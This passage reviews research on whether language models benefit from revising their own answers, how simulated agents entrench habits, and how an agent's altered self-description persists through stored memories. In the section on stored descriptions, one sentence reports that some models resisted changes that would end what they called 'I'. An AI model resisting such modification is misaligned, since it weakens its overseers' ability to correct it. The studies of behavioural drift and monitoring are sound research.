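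Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 openly available models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. If A is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

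$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-A)R-AH$$

Revision therefore helps only if A is below R/(R + H). A small Llama model repaired 35% of its wrong answers in mathematics and spoiled 19% of its right ones, so revision would help if its initial accuracy was below about 65%. Its initial accuracy was 17%, and revision raised it by 25.5 points. A larger Llama model repaired 35% of its wrong answers in reading comprehension and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but its initial accuracy of 89% was just above its threshold of 87%, and it lost about 1 point.

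An agent that knew these three numbers about itself could decide when to trust its revisions, which would be a good use for a compressed self-model. Zhang tested a similar idea with a separate classifier that used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to determine whether to ask for a revision. On reading comprehension, one Qwen model scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. But on the questions about cause and effect, revision raised another Qwen model from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier prevented the entire gain. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show in every case that the test examples were new to the classifier.

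Like Tomaszewski's self-model, the classifier was a separate program. It learned from examples marked right or wrong, so the language model never had to represent how often its revisions help.

None of these experiments shows that a model used a self-model to correct its answers. A model can check a proposed solution to a formula using only the formula and the solution. In both studies, each model revised only its own answers, so we can't tell whether it would have corrected another model's answers equally well.

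Repeated self-correction doesn't require a self-model either. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that repeated rounds of revision converge, and attributes this to instructions that activate stable concepts and reduce the model's uncertainty. The standard for revision here comes from the person who wrote the instructions.

These revisions also leave the model's weights unchanged, so it is just as likely to make the same first mistake in a new conversation. Further training can make models better at checking their work, as Zhang notes, but then it is the training that corrects the disposition.

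### When a stored description keeps a tendency going

A self-model can also hinder change. Suppose the professor pins up a card that reads "I don't finish long reviews", and declines every long review because of it. As with his low fixed point, the card may be true only because he believes it. If he also comes to see the tendency as part of who he is, he may defend it, much as some models resisted changes that would end what they had learned to call "I".

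In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) simulated five initially identical agents whose habits became entrenched. Each agent could be calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic at any moment. At every step, a formula scored how well the agent's current state fitted its needs, which drifted at random and separately for each agent. A good fit strengthened the agent's preference for that state, so the agent entered it more often and had more chances to strengthen the preference.

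Liu ran this for 600 steps with 30 different random starting points. The predictability of an agent's next state, where 1 means certain, rose from 0.25 to 0.84 on average. In one run, an agent had settled into an impulsive state by step 7, while another changed its dominant state twice and settled only at step 508. In a comparison group, the program recorded the scores but never applied them, and predictability stayed at 0.25.

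The agents could still change their preferences. In another experiment, Liu reversed the payoff after 300 steps, so that each visit to an agent's favourite state weakened its preference for that state. All 150 agents switched to a new favourite, typically after about 150 steps. They got plenty of evidence because they kept visiting their old favourite, whereas the professor gets none because he declines every long review.

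The simulation has serious limits as evidence about self-models, because it shows a habit strengthening itself without any self-description. The reinforcement was built into the equations, and the comparison group had no way to develop preferences. The step Liu calls reflection was a line of arithmetic in these runs, and the language model only described the finished agents in the first person. The preferences drove behaviour only in the way a thermostat's set point does. Each agent also kept a running average of its own behaviour, which Liu calls its self-model, but this average did not affect what the agent did.

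Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a written self-description more directly. The original description of the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for brief, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original. A second language model scored how strongly the agent's answers about five risky decisions showed the decisive style.

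| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with the description then in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The new description alone raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of these (68%) remained after Tallam restored the old one. The restored description no longer matched the agent's behaviour, so Tallam recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour over time instead of relying on its description.

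But the memories recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers. An agent that remembered this might try to give such answers whatever it believed about itself, so the result doesn't show that a changed self-model survived in memory.

A second experiment, which avoided this problem, used two different models and replaced the memories with the same 50 unrelated technical questions and answers every time. After Tallam restored the original description, the answers were still about 80% as far in meaning from the original answers as they had been with the new description and the added text. But none of the tested models had written the 50 items, so the items couldn't contain any record of how the agent had behaved under the new description. Tallam accepts that the remaining difference may be due only to the extra text in the prompt.
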